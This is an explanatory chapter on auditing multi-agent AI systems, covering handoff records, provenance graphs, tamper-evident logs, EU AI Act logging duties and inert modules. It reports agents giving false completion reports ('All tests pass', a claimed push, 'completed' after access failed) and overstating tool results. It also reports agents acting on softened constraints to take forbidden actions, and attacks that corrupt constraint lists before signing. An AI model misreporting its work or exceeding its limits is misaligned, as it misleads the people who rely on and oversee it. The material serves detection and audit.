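A message changes what its recipient knows, so a log entry that contains only "message sent" omits most of the message's effect. Modules and agents send each other tasks, findings and limits. The recipient usually acts on a message without seeing the context behind it, so an auditor needs to check whether the recipient received everything it needed. Messages to people are mostly claims about the agent's work. A customer who reads "I have refunded you" can't inspect the tool calls, so the auditor needs to check whether the claim is true.

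### What a message record contains

A *handoff* is the transfer of a task and its context from one agent or module to another. For example, the online shop's support agent might hand the €40 refund to a separate payment agent.

| Field | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Sender | Support agent, version 12 |
| Recipient | Payment agent |
| Type | Request (other types include report and refusal) |
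| Content | Exact text: "Refund €40 for order 1187 to the original card" |
| Evidence cited | Order record read at 10:02; customer's photo of the damaged item |
| Authority delegated | One refund of at most €40 on order 1187, until 11:00 |

A message's type matters most when something goes wrong. If the payment agent replies "I can't do this refund", a rule may forbid the refund or the payment service may be down. The support agent should give up if a rule forbids the refund, but can try again later if the service is down.

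The authority field lets an auditor trace responsibility back through several agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) describes an agent A that delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor can't tell that A started the task. The field also needs an expiry time, because agents can act on approvals that have lapsed, as Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*

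### Typed messages in FIPA-ACL, MCP and A2A

Older agent languages required the sender to declare the type of every message. These types were based on the *speech act*, a term from the philosophy of language for something a speaker does by speaking, such as requesting or promising. FIPA-ACL, which the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents standardised in 2002, has 22 such acts. An agent sends "refuse" if it will not carry out a request and "failure" if it tried but failed, giving a reason in either case. A program can sort these replies without interpreting any text.

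The standard defines the acts by the sender's mental state. For example, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it. Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can check an agent's beliefs from outside. An auditor can therefore tell from the label what the sender declared, but not whether the sender was sincere.

LLM agents mostly exchange ordinary text inside newer formats. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and that Google proposed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other.

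| Field | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | Fields in the message | Known from the connection | A role ("user" or "agent"); identity known from the connection |
| Type | One of 22 acts | Request, result, error or notification | None for the message; the task has a state |
| Content | Text in a declared language | Method and arguments, or a result | Text, files or structured data |
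| Evidence cited | No separate field | No separate field | No separate field |
| Authority delegated | No separate field | Access token outside the message | Credentials outside the message |

A2A's task states include "rejected", "failed" and "input required", which cover some of what "refuse" and "failure" expressed. But a state describes the whole task, so a program may not be able to tell a progress update from a warning about a spending limit. MCP and A2A both allow extra metadata, where a builder can record the evidence and the delegated authority. The builder also has to store the messages, because the protocols define only what passes between the two sides.

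### A renewal cap that never arrived

Shekkizhar and colleagues publish excerpts from a run in which a coordinator agent handled a request for a special discount. The coordinator asked a legal specialist agent whether a legal review existed. The specialist replied that the review had approved the offer with conditions, including a 7.0% cap on price increases at renewal. The coordinator sent only one message to a third agent, which was responsible for the customer database, and that message requested a read-only lookup. The final database lacked the approved terms, the decision and the link to the legal record.

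| Sender and recipient | Type | Is the 7.0% cap in the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator to legal specialist | Request for any existing review | No, the coordinator did not know it yet |
| Legal specialist to coordinator | Report with conditions | Yes |
| Coordinator to database agent | Request for a lookup | No |

To find where a constraint was lost, an auditor can list every message that contains it and identify the last agent to receive it. Here that agent is the coordinator. No message to the database agent included the cap, so repairing that agent would not fix the problem. Someone who looked only at the database might wrongly conclude that the database agent had ignored the cap.

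A constraint can stay in the text of a handoff but no longer restrict anyone, so searching for its wording isn't enough. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who blocks the sending of a document until a security review has approved it. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. Sun and colleagues recommend checking a handoff for four things: that the action must stop, what has to happen before it can go ahead, who can resolve the block, and what the agent may do meanwhile.

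They tested this on synthetic office tasks in which the reviewer had always identified the problem correctly. When a model compressed the handoff over several steps, the constraint lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. In another test, they replayed 64 mostly damaged handoffs with two executor set-ups, which chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. Restoring all four items reduced this to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation, without changing the handoffs, reduced it to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective, so an auditor who looked only at the final actions would have seen almost no sign of the problem. The 85.2% probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, because the executor was told that caveats alone were no reason to stop.

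A builder can protect constraints by passing them on separately from the summary. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which the first agent quotes each requirement word for word from the user's request and adds a condition that code can check. Code removes any item whose quotation does not occur in the request, signs the list cryptographically, and later checks the final decision against it. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this reduced violations under attack from 69.4% to 9.0% of runs.

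The signature protects the list only after the first agent has written it. When the researchers inserted one malicious line before signing, violations rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. Every violating decision came with a correctly signed but already corrupted list. An auditor therefore needs the user's original request as well as the signed list.

### How many failures come from communication

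*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of failures in multi-agent systems. It applies MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, to 1,642 traces. Six of the modes involve interactions between agents, such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. These six make up about 32% of the failures.

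That figure is a loose measure of communication failures. The largest of the six modes (13.2 percentage points) is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can occur even in an agent that communicates with no one. Without it, about 19% remains. The figure also probably misses some communication failures that fall in other categories. For example, Shekkizhar and colleagues match the loss of a constraint during delegation most closely to MAST's "disobey task specification", which is not one of the six. Anyone who wants to know how often handoffs fail in their own system will have to count the failures in their own message records.

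In October 2026, Shekkizhar and colleagues extended this work to agents that represent different people or organisations and can't see each other's files. Their taxonomy has 20 modes, based on more than 2,500 runs with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claims about how often each mode occurs, so the taxonomy does not update the 32% figure.

Several of the new modes are visible only in message records. In one legal task, the lead agent's memo listed an expert report as "not reviewed because not provided". Another agent in the directory had the report, but the message log shows that the lead never contacted anybody. In a dispute over a service contract, both sides filed matching credits of $24,000 and passed all ten outcome checks. The messages show, however, that the vendor's agent had revealed confidential analysis to the customer's agent.

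The researchers also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If three agents repeat the same fact, the repetition may add no evidence, so an auditor should trace the evidence fields back to where the fact entered the conversation.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Some agents skip text and send each other the numbers that a model computes internally. As a language model reads, it computes a key vector and a value vector for every token at each layer and stores them in a *KV cache*, which it uses to generate the next token. When agents communicate in text, the sender turns its internal state into words, and the receiver has to compute a new cache from those words.

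*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to pass the cache itself between agents. The program joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions at every layer, then renumbers the positions so that the receiver can process both as one continuous text. Both agents have to use the same model, since a different model could not use the vectors. Cache-to-Cache, a method for agents with different models, trains an adapter that translates one model's cache for the other. According to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), other methods send averaged word vectors or the output of the model's last layer.

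Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a small adapter that sends a compressed summary of what the receiving agent does not yet know. In experiments they describe as early, the adapter was 8.5 times faster than sending text, produced 23% more exactly correct answers, and raised F1, a score that gives credit for partly correct answers, by 7.5%.

An auditor loses the ability to read the message. Nobody can search a cache for "7.0%" or see whether a missing approval still counts as a reason to stop. Storage is also a problem. A full cache takes up this many bytes per token:

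$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of vectors) per layer, $d$ the length of each vector and $b$ the bytes per number. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of length 128, so at 2 bytes per number each token takes about 131 kilobytes. A 1,000-token message takes 131 megabytes, compared with about 4 kilobytes as English text.

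An auditor who has the stored cache and the same model version can load the cache and ask the model what it contains, but the answer is newly generated text and may be wrong. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark to check whether a cache was altered in transit, but an unaltered cache is no easier to read. Other designs send text together with the vectors, which *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes as an attempt to keep more control over the exchange. The receiver may still act on something that is only in the vectors, so an auditor can't determine what the receiver learned from the text alone.

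Agents that an auditor will treat as a single module can exchange vectors instead of text for speed. Requirements, approvals and delegated authority should still pass between agents as text or typed fields, and code should check them as they pass.

### Recovering authorship from the final text

Sometimes only the finished text survives, for instance when somebody copies a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *implicit execution tracing*, which marks each agent's text as the agent writes it. Each agent has a secret key, which the program uses at each token to make some words slightly more likely than others. Readers don't notice the pattern, but an auditor with all the keys can test for it.

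For each token $j$ and agent $a$, the auditor computes a score $x_j(a)$ that measures how well the token fits the agent's pattern, then averages it over the $w$ tokens that start at position $t$:

$$\bar{x}_t(a) = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \cdots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}$$

The average stays near zero for agents that did not write the passage. A change in the highest-scoring agent suggests a boundary between two authors. The researchers used windows of 64 tokens.

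In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text, never exceeded 32.1%. Two existing watermarks, adapted so that each agent had its own key, reached 74.4% to 84.2%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from watermarking in general.

Knowing which agent wrote a passage is only a first step towards finding out which agent caused a failure. The researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agent was at fault. It was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the procedure, when authorship was recovered from the marks, and in 0% to 4.2% without the marks, because the transcripts no longer named any agent. With the original names intact, it was still right in only 33% to 54% of cases, so the model's weakness at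 this task accounts for much of the remaining error.

The method works only if the builder can alter how each model picks its words and every agent cooperates. The researchers did not test deliberate forgery. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The marks identify the agent that wrote the words, which may not be the agent that supplied the idea. If a research agent reports a false figure and a writing agent paraphrases it, the marks will point to the writing agent. Marked text is therefore a useful backup for message records but can't replace them.

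### Checking the final report against the actions

Users often read only the agent's last message. To check that message, an auditor splits it into separate claims, decides what record would establish each one, and looks for that record. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "I checked your order and refunded €40. I've also emailed you a receipt, and the money will arrive by Friday."

| Claim | Record that would establish it | What the log contains | Verdict |
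|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the order | A database read of order 1187 | The read and the order it returned | Supported |
| Refunded €40 | The provider's confirmation of a completed refund | A €40 request, result "accepted", status "pending" | Too strong |
| Emailed a receipt | A sent email with the receipt | No email call | Unsupported |
| Money arrives by Friday | An estimate from the provider | No estimate | Unsupported |

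A corrected report would say that the provider has accepted a €40 refund but has not yet completed it. The log contains no email call, but this proves the claim about the receipt false only if the log covers every way the agent could send email. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that gaps in the log can make an honest agent seem to have invented an action, and they checked by hand the actions flagged as invented.

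Real reports contain similar errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' claims with their logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and text searches through the test files. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote server when it had only checked their status.

A reviewer with little time can start with agents' final reports that claim full completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the nine final reports that conflicted with the records all claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

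It also helps to judge each claim in a report separately, because a single verdict on the whole report can hide either an accurate claim or a false one. In one *DecepEval* (2026) case, an agent was supposed to revoke a login credential but could not get access. Its report accurately recorded "access_failed" but falsely gave the overall state as "completed".

Many misleading reports describe a real action but overstate what it shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that filtered a code checker's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms". That line shows that the checker ran, but not whether it found any errors. The paper recommends wording that stays within the evidence, such as "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms."

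An agent can also overstate its work because a tool's results are worded misleadingly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared clear and misleading wordings of the same tool results. Agents overstated the scope of a result in all 120 answers with the misleading wording and in 9 of 120 with the clear wording. Because a claim can agree with the tool's message and still be false, the auditor should check important claims in the report against the recorded effect as well as the tool's reply.

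Finally, the auditor should work backwards from the log to the report. If the payment agent sent €1,187 by mistake and then recovered the excess, "I refunded €40" may be true of the final balance, but the customer will want an explanation for the two extra entries on the bank statement.

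## Joining the records into one decision trail

An auditor who checks an agent's final report usually needs records from several modules, and can follow a decision through them only if the records link to one another.

### A rebooking run

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to rebook employees' flights, and an airline cancels somebody's Friday flight to Berlin. The agent takes ten actions that matter for the company's travel rules, but the log contains only nine of them.

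| Step | Time | Action | Result | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Read the airline's email | Friday flight cancelled, old fare €180 | – |
| 2 | 09:01 | Read the stored notes on the trip | Traveller must be in Berlin by 18:00 | 1 |
| 3 | 09:02 | Search for flights | A arrives 16:40, €310; B arrives 20:15, €190 | 1 |
| 4 | 09:04 | Hold a seat on flight A | Hold number H7 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 09:05 | Ask for approval of the extra €130 | Request sent to the approval queue | 1, 3, 4 |
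| 6 | 09:12 | Collect the reply | "Approved" | 5 |
| Not logged | 09:13 | Check the price again | Still €310 | – |
| 7 | 09:14 | Pay for flight A | Ticket | 3, 4, 6 |
| 8 | 09:15 | Claim a refund for the old ticket | Claim accepted | 1, 7 |
| 9 | 09:16 | Message the traveller | New arrival time, new fare, refund claim | 3, 7, 8 |

The planner's choice of flight A has its own plan record, written between steps 3 and 4. The table leaves it out because choosing a flight changes nothing outside the agent. The unlogged price check happened inside the payment tool, where nobody had set up recording. The auditor knows about it only because the airline's records list a price query for hold H7 at 09:13.

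### Identifiers and links

Every record needs a *run identifier*, which all records of the same run share, and a *step identifier* of its own. If the agent hands the payment to another agent, the message should include the run identifier. Otherwise the auditor has to match the two logs by timestamp, and the agents' clocks may differ. An airline's records won't contain the company's run identifier, so the log should also store outside references such as H7.

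A *parent link* connects a step to the operation that started it. Steps 4 to 7 might all have the parent "book flight A", which lets a reader collapse a long run into a few operations. But a parent link doesn't show what information a step used. The payment, for example, relied on the search in step 3, which belongs to a different operation.

The "relied on" column contains *dependency links*, which connect a step to the earlier steps whose results it used. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) grades these links by the evidence for them. A link is *observed* if the ordinary trace shows the access, such as a read of a named file. It is *declared* if the builder added logging to record what each step read and wrote, and *inferred* if it rests on an assumption. The log should store each link's grade, because an auditor may want to discard the inferred links.

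### Why time order is not enough

A step can depend only on earlier steps, and rarely on all of them. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that write to a shared log and draw on a shared budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the system's state. If the log lists the $45,000 payment first, a reader may conclude that the other agent ignored it, when that agent never saw it.

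The nine logged steps of the rebooking run form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and 16 of these pairs have a declared dependency in the log. The weakest possible assumption, which Zhao calls *full history*, is that each step used every earlier step. It would link all 36 pairs and produce the same graph for any other nine-step run, so a reader could learn only the run's length from the links.

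Zhao used narrower rules to recover links from existing traces. One rule links a change to every earlier database read, which would connect the payment to steps 1, 2 and 3 if all three count as reads. Another links each access to the previous access to the same resource, which for the payment is the hold in step 4. A third links a step that uses an identifier to the latest step that produced that identifier. The payment uses H7, so this rule also links it to step 4.

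None of these rules would link the payment to the approval in step 6, because the payment tool takes no input from the approval. The builder could change the tool to require an approval number. The link would then be visible in the call's arguments, and the agent could no longer pay without an approval number.

Even an observed link shows only that two steps had access to the same thing. Zhao tested whether such links help predict which runs fail, using six collections of runs. For comparison, Zhao built altered graphs in which each step kept the same number of links, but to different earlier steps. Zhao scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Predictions from the real links scored 0.0003 lower on average than those from the altered links, and no collection showed a reliable difference.

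The test could have missed a real benefit, because rewiring the links this way cannot change two of the four graph measures used for the predictions. But it does show that a dependency graph can predict failures about as well with the wrong links as with the right ones, so good predictions don't give an auditor reason to trust a particular link.

### Provenance graphs

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of information came from and what was derived from it. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, represents provenance as a graph with three types of node. An *entity* is a thing, such as an email, a price list or a ticket. An *activity*, such as the flight search, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, in PROV's sense, is any person, company or thing responsible for an activity.

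| PROV relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| used | Payment | Hold H7 |
| wasGeneratedBy | Ticket | Payment |
| wasDerivedFrom | Plan to take flight A | Search results and the note about 18:00 |
| wasAssociatedWith | Payment | Execution module |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Execution module | Traveller |

These links point from a result back to its source, so a reader can trace a decision by following them. Zhao notes that such a graph does not link steps that ran one after the other but exchanged nothing. The log therefore also has to record times so that a reader can check rules about the order of unrelated steps.

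PROV's categories are deliberately general. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific format, Agent-BOM, named after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. Agent-BOM is a graph with two layers. One holds parts that exist independently of any run, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory, and the other holds what arises during a run, including goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links such as "reads_from", "invokes" and "delegates_to" connect the nodes. Attributes record, for example, how far a source can be trusted and whether a user confirmed an action. If the flight search tool turns out to have supplied outdated prices, an auditor can start at the tool's node and find every run that used it.

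In Agent-BOM, an audit rule specifies a starting point, a path to follow backwards, a path to follow forwards, and the conditions that make the result a violation. To look for tool misuse, the auditor starts at a tool, goes back to see whether untrusted content influenced the call, then goes forward to see whether the call had effects beyond the task. These checks can distinguish a file deletion the user requested from an identical one that a malicious document caused.

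Li and colleagues reconstructed four attack scenarios this way in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. They assume that the software collecting the records works correctly and that nobody can tamper with it. A link in the graph from a "reasoning" node to a "decision" node is also only as reliable as the model's reasoning text.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, extend the graph to the people and companies behind each component. They want to use it to divide responsibility for harm, and they define the causal contribution of a party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ in a run $\tau$ as

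$$\kappa = P(\omega \mid \tau) - P(\omega \mid \tau')$$

where $\tau'$ is the same run without the party's relevant decisions, or with neutral ones in their place. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of overpaying when the search provider supplies outdated prices, and a 10% chance when the prices are current. The provider's contribution is then 0.5. Hu and colleagues make each party's responsibility proportional to its contribution, but only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen. Any remainder falls to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring.

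Nobody can observe the second probability directly, and Hu and colleagues call $\kappa$ "a theoretical anchor". In their preliminary experiments, they instead trained monitors to recognise partial runs that resemble failed ones. In a web-navigation example, a badly aimed search query puts the run in a state with a failure risk of 0.51, and they trace this to the developer of the search skill. But a high failure risk after such queries doesn't show that the query caused the failure, because difficult tasks may lead to both bad queries and failures. Estimating the developer's contribution would require comparing these runs with ones in which somebody had corrected the query.

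### Following one decision backwards

Suppose the company's finance department asks why the agent paid €310 when a €190 flight was available. An auditor starts at the payment in step 7, which links to the search, the hold and the approval. The hold links to the plan record, which shows that the agent chose flight A because flight B arrives too late. The plan record links to the search results and the note about 18:00. The note's record shows that it came from a message the traveller wrote two weeks earlier: "I have to be in Berlin by six on Friday." The trail ends there because the message came from outside the agent. The auditor can answer that flight B would have arrived more than two hours after the traveller's deadline.

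The approval leads back to the request in step 5 and the queue that received it. Managers and their assistants can both answer requests in that queue, and the log doesn't show who answered this one, so this branch ends at an unknown person.

An auditor can also follow the links forwards. If the traveller's meeting had moved to Saturday, making the note out of date, the links from step 2 would lead to every step from 4 to 9. Someone correcting the mistake would then know to check the refund claim and the message as well as the ticket. The links are still only declared dependencies, and the auditor would need an intervention to establish whether the note changed the planner's choice.

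### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach. Each part of that verdict depends on a different property of the records.

| Dimension | Part of the verdict | Main measure | Rebooking run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Coverage: share of relevant actions in the log | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| | | Fidelity: share of required fields in the logged actions | 45/54 = 0.83 |
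| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of the run's phases visible in the log | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied | Decidability: share of rules that the log can decide | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is protected | Level from 0 (none) to 3 (signed) | 2 (hash-chained) |

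Let $R$ be the set of relevant actions and $C$ the set of those in the log. For a logged action $a$, let $n(a)$ be the number of fields an auditor needs and $k(a)$ the number of those present. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{a \in C} \frac{k(a)}{n(a)}$$

In the rebooking run, each action needs six fields: the time, the component that acted, its target, the input, the output, and the person or standing permission that authorised it. The log's format has no field for authorisation, so each of the nine logged actions has five of its six fields, or 45 of 54 in total. Fidelity is the average of each action's share of required fields, and it equals 45/54 here because every action needs the same number of fields. If one action had both of its two required fields and another had five of ten, fidelity would be 0.75, although only 7 of the 12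 fields were present.

The phases are gathering information, reserving, getting approval, purchasing and reporting. The log shows all five, so lifecycle coverage is perfect even though one action within the purchase is missing. *Gap burden*, which Nian and colleagues also measure, is zero because it counts only the steps or time in phases that are entirely missing from the log.

A chain of responsibility links the component that acted, through anyone who approved it, to the person who started the task. The chain is incomplete for the approval, the payment that depended on it, and the unlogged price check.

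Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every main measure meets a threshold chosen for that deployment. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and they have not yet demonstrated a full audit of one system. Their measures also give every action equal weight, so coverage would still be 0.90 if the log had missed the payment instead of the price check. A coverage figure should therefore come with a list of the missing actions.

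### One missing field, one missing action

The company has five rules for rebooking.

| Rule | Evidence in the log | Verdict from the log |
|---|---|---|
| The new flight arrives before the traveller's deadline | 16:40, deadline 18:00 | Complied |
| The agent claims a refund only after buying the new ticket | Payment 09:14, claim 09:15 | Complied |
| The agent tells the traveller the new fare | Text of the message | Complied |
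| The agent checks the price at most ten minutes before paying | Search 09:02, payment 09:14 | Violated |
| A manager approves any fare increase above €100 | "Approved", without a name or role | Undecidable |

The last rule illustrates a proposition that Nian and colleagues prove. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a rule $\pi$ needs, and $S_\pi$ the steps whose records could help decide it. If a field in $F_\pi$ is missing from the record of every step in $S_\pi$, the verdict is $\bot$, meaning that the record can't decide the rule. However many rebookings the company logged in this format, it still wouldn't know whether a manager had approved any of them.

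The proof is short because a required field is, by definition, one needed to reach the verdict. The result holds only if the field is missing from every entry and the rule needs it in the case at hand. An approver's name in the payment entry would be enough even if the approval entry lacked it. If the fare had risen by only €40, the log would show compliance without an approver's name.

A builder can avoid most such gaps by listing the fields each rule needs before designing the log. Adding a field later helps only with future runs. If the agent's log for a past run omits the approver's name, an auditor might still find it in the approval tool's own records.

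The price rule counts as decidable because the log contains both times it needs, but the verdict is wrong. The agent complied through the unlogged check one minute before the payment. A decidability of 0.80 therefore means that a verdict can be reached from the log for four of the five rules, and here only three of those verdicts are correct.

### Append-only, hash-chained and signed logs

Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At level 0, somebody can change an entry without anyone noticing. Level 1 is an *append-only* log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. The storage system enforces this rule, so an administrator who can bypass that system can still alter the log.

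Level 2 is a *hash chain*. The program computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins the two pieces of data. If somebody changes €310 to €210 in step 7, its fingerprint no longer matches the stored $h_7$. Replacing $h_7$ would break the match at step 8, and so on to the end. A person who controls the whole log can recompute all the later fingerprints, however, or delete the last few entries and leave a valid shorter chain. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control.

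Level 3 adds *digital signatures*. The program signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them without relying on the original system. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this content. If the company that runs the agent holds the key, it can sign a false log. Signing an old log doesn't prove that nobody changed it earlier, so the program should sign entries as it writes them.

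All three methods protect what the program wrote, whether or not it was true. In Sterling's design, one component decides on every proposed change and writes exactly one entry for each decision, including refusals and the rule behind them. Sterling proves that these entries record the decisions faithfully, but relies on the surrounding harness to record outside signals accurately. The ledger would preserve a wrong price if an airline's website showed one.

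These methods also do not show that a log is complete. The rebooking log would pass every check of its hash chain, because the price check never produced an entry and so none was removed. Comparing the log with records from a gateway, bank or airline is a better test of completeness.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for high-risk systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. An agent that only rebooks flights would probably not be high-risk.

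The European Union's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change both periods.

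None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

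The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. Article 12 is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the period of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A similar field for the approver would have made it possible to tell whether the company's fifth rule was followed.

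Article 12 does not mention dependency links or protection against tampering, so a log could satisfy it and still be hard to use in an audit. Technical standards may eventually add detail, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

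### Privacy and storage

The rebooking log contains a traveller's movements, employer and private messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the data minimisation principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but have not shown which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

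Designing the log around the company's rules can reduce the conflict. For example, the approval rule requires the approver's role, so the log could store "manager, reference 417" while a separate system with stricter access stores the name. The builder could also leave out parts of the traveller's profile that no rule, dependency link or likely investigation needs.

Deletion is harder in a hash-chained log, because removing an entry breaks the chain. A common solution is to store the personal content separately and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete the content without affecting the other entries, but an auditor can no longer check what it contained. The remaining hash may also reveal the deleted content. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. To prevent this, the program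 should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content.

The links take up little space. In common formats, a run identifier takes 16 bytes, a step identifier, a parent link and three dependency links together take 40, a hash takes 32 and a signature takes 64. The total is 152 bytes per step, or 7.6 kilobytes for a run of 50 steps. The full prompts of 50 long model calls can take up about 20 megabytes. At 1,000 such runs a day, six months of prompts would fill about 3.7 terabytes, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for the links, hashes and signatures. A company can therefore keep the structure of the trail for longer than its contents, but once the contents are deleted, the trail shows only which steps relied on which.

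## Testing whether a module influences the decision

A decision trail can contain a complete and correctly signed record from a planner that had no effect. A dependency link doesn't rule this out, because it shows only access to the plan. To find out whether the plan mattered, somebody has to trace it through the code, or change it and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### An audit of 25 named modules

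An audit from October 2026 found modules without influence throughout one real agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined an openly available system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names from cognitive science, such as "causal reasoning", "theory of mind" and "global workspace". They asked four questions about each module:

1. What does the code compute?
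2. Is it a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, placeholder code, or a name with nothing behind it?
3. Does the computed value reach any output?
4. What side effects does the module have?

A value counted as reaching an output only if it could change the program's next step or the content it returned.

| Verdict | Modules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The value never reaches any output | 18 | The causal reasoning module's function for simulating an intervention returns an empty result |
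| The value appears only as decoration or unused metadata | 4 | An emotion module adds the prefix "[FIRM]" to a text |
| The program discards a real computation | 1 | A controller computes how to adjust its output, then ignores the result |
| A call to an LLM omits the module's own results | 1 | An "integrator" computes seven results that nothing reads |
| The module reports actions that never happened | 1 | Without a connection to the outside world, the kernel marks every action as successful |

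None of the 25 modules influenced which step the program carried out next (its control flow). The global workspace module, which should respond to what the other modules contain, returned the same score of 0.3867 for 200 different contents. A module for coordinating two "hemispheres" returned the same balance value for five different settings. Both modules ran and produced output, so a log of calls would not have revealed the problem.

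The researchers also ran 12 experiments, 11 of them on this system, and set 61 criteria before collecting the data. The results confirmed 53 criteria, falsified five, partly settled two and left one ambiguous. Many of the confirmed criteria predicted that a module would do nothing useful, so the 53 confirmations measure the accuracy of the researchers' predictions rather than the usefulness of the modules.

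### Five classes of failure

| Class | What is wrong | Example | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline defect | Faulty surrounding code cuts off a real algorithm | The planner | Good |
| Algorithm defect | The mathematics is wrong | A reward-learning module whose estimates grow without limit | Moderate |
| Definitional absence | Nothing implements the operation that defines the concept | An "active inference" module that never minimises the quantity it should minimise | Needs a new implementation |
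| Silent side effect | The module disturbs unrelated parts of the program | A memory module that resets the random number generator the whole program shares | Contained: give the module its own generator |
| Dead wiring | Useful inputs never reach the code, or nothing calls it | A filter connected to four modules that never calls them | Mixed |

The planner's repair was the most successful. As shipped, the planner failed on the example in its own documentation and solved one of 36 test tasks (0.028). After four fixes it solved 23 (0.639). The researchers had predicted that these fixes would be enough, and reported that they were wrong. After a fifth fix it solved all 36 (1.000). The researchers had written the tasks themselves, and the tasks tested only the planner. The results therefore show that the planner's algorithm worked once the defects were fixed, but not that the rest of the agent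 would use its plans.

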